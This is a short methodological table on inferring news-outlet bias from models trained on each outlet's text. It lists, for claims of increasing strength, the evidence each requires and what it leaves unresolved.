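| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The models' predictions differ. | Many templates fixed in advance, several training runs per outlet, and a correction for the number of comparisons | Whether the difference comes from the outlets' wording, the amount of text or the events covered |
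| The texts differ in wording. | All of the above, plus equal amounts of text on the same events, shuffled outlet labels as a placebo, and passages in the original articles that confirm the difference | Whether the difference is political |
| The outlet is slanted. | All of the above, plus a named comparison, tests with neutral entities, checks for house style and quotation, and blind human coding that finds the same difference; for slant in story selection, a count of coverage instead of matched events | Whether the facts justify the difference |
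| The outlet is unfair. | Evidence of slant, plus a stated standard of fairness, independent facts about the events, and an argument that the coverage violates the standard | Whether readers accept the standard |
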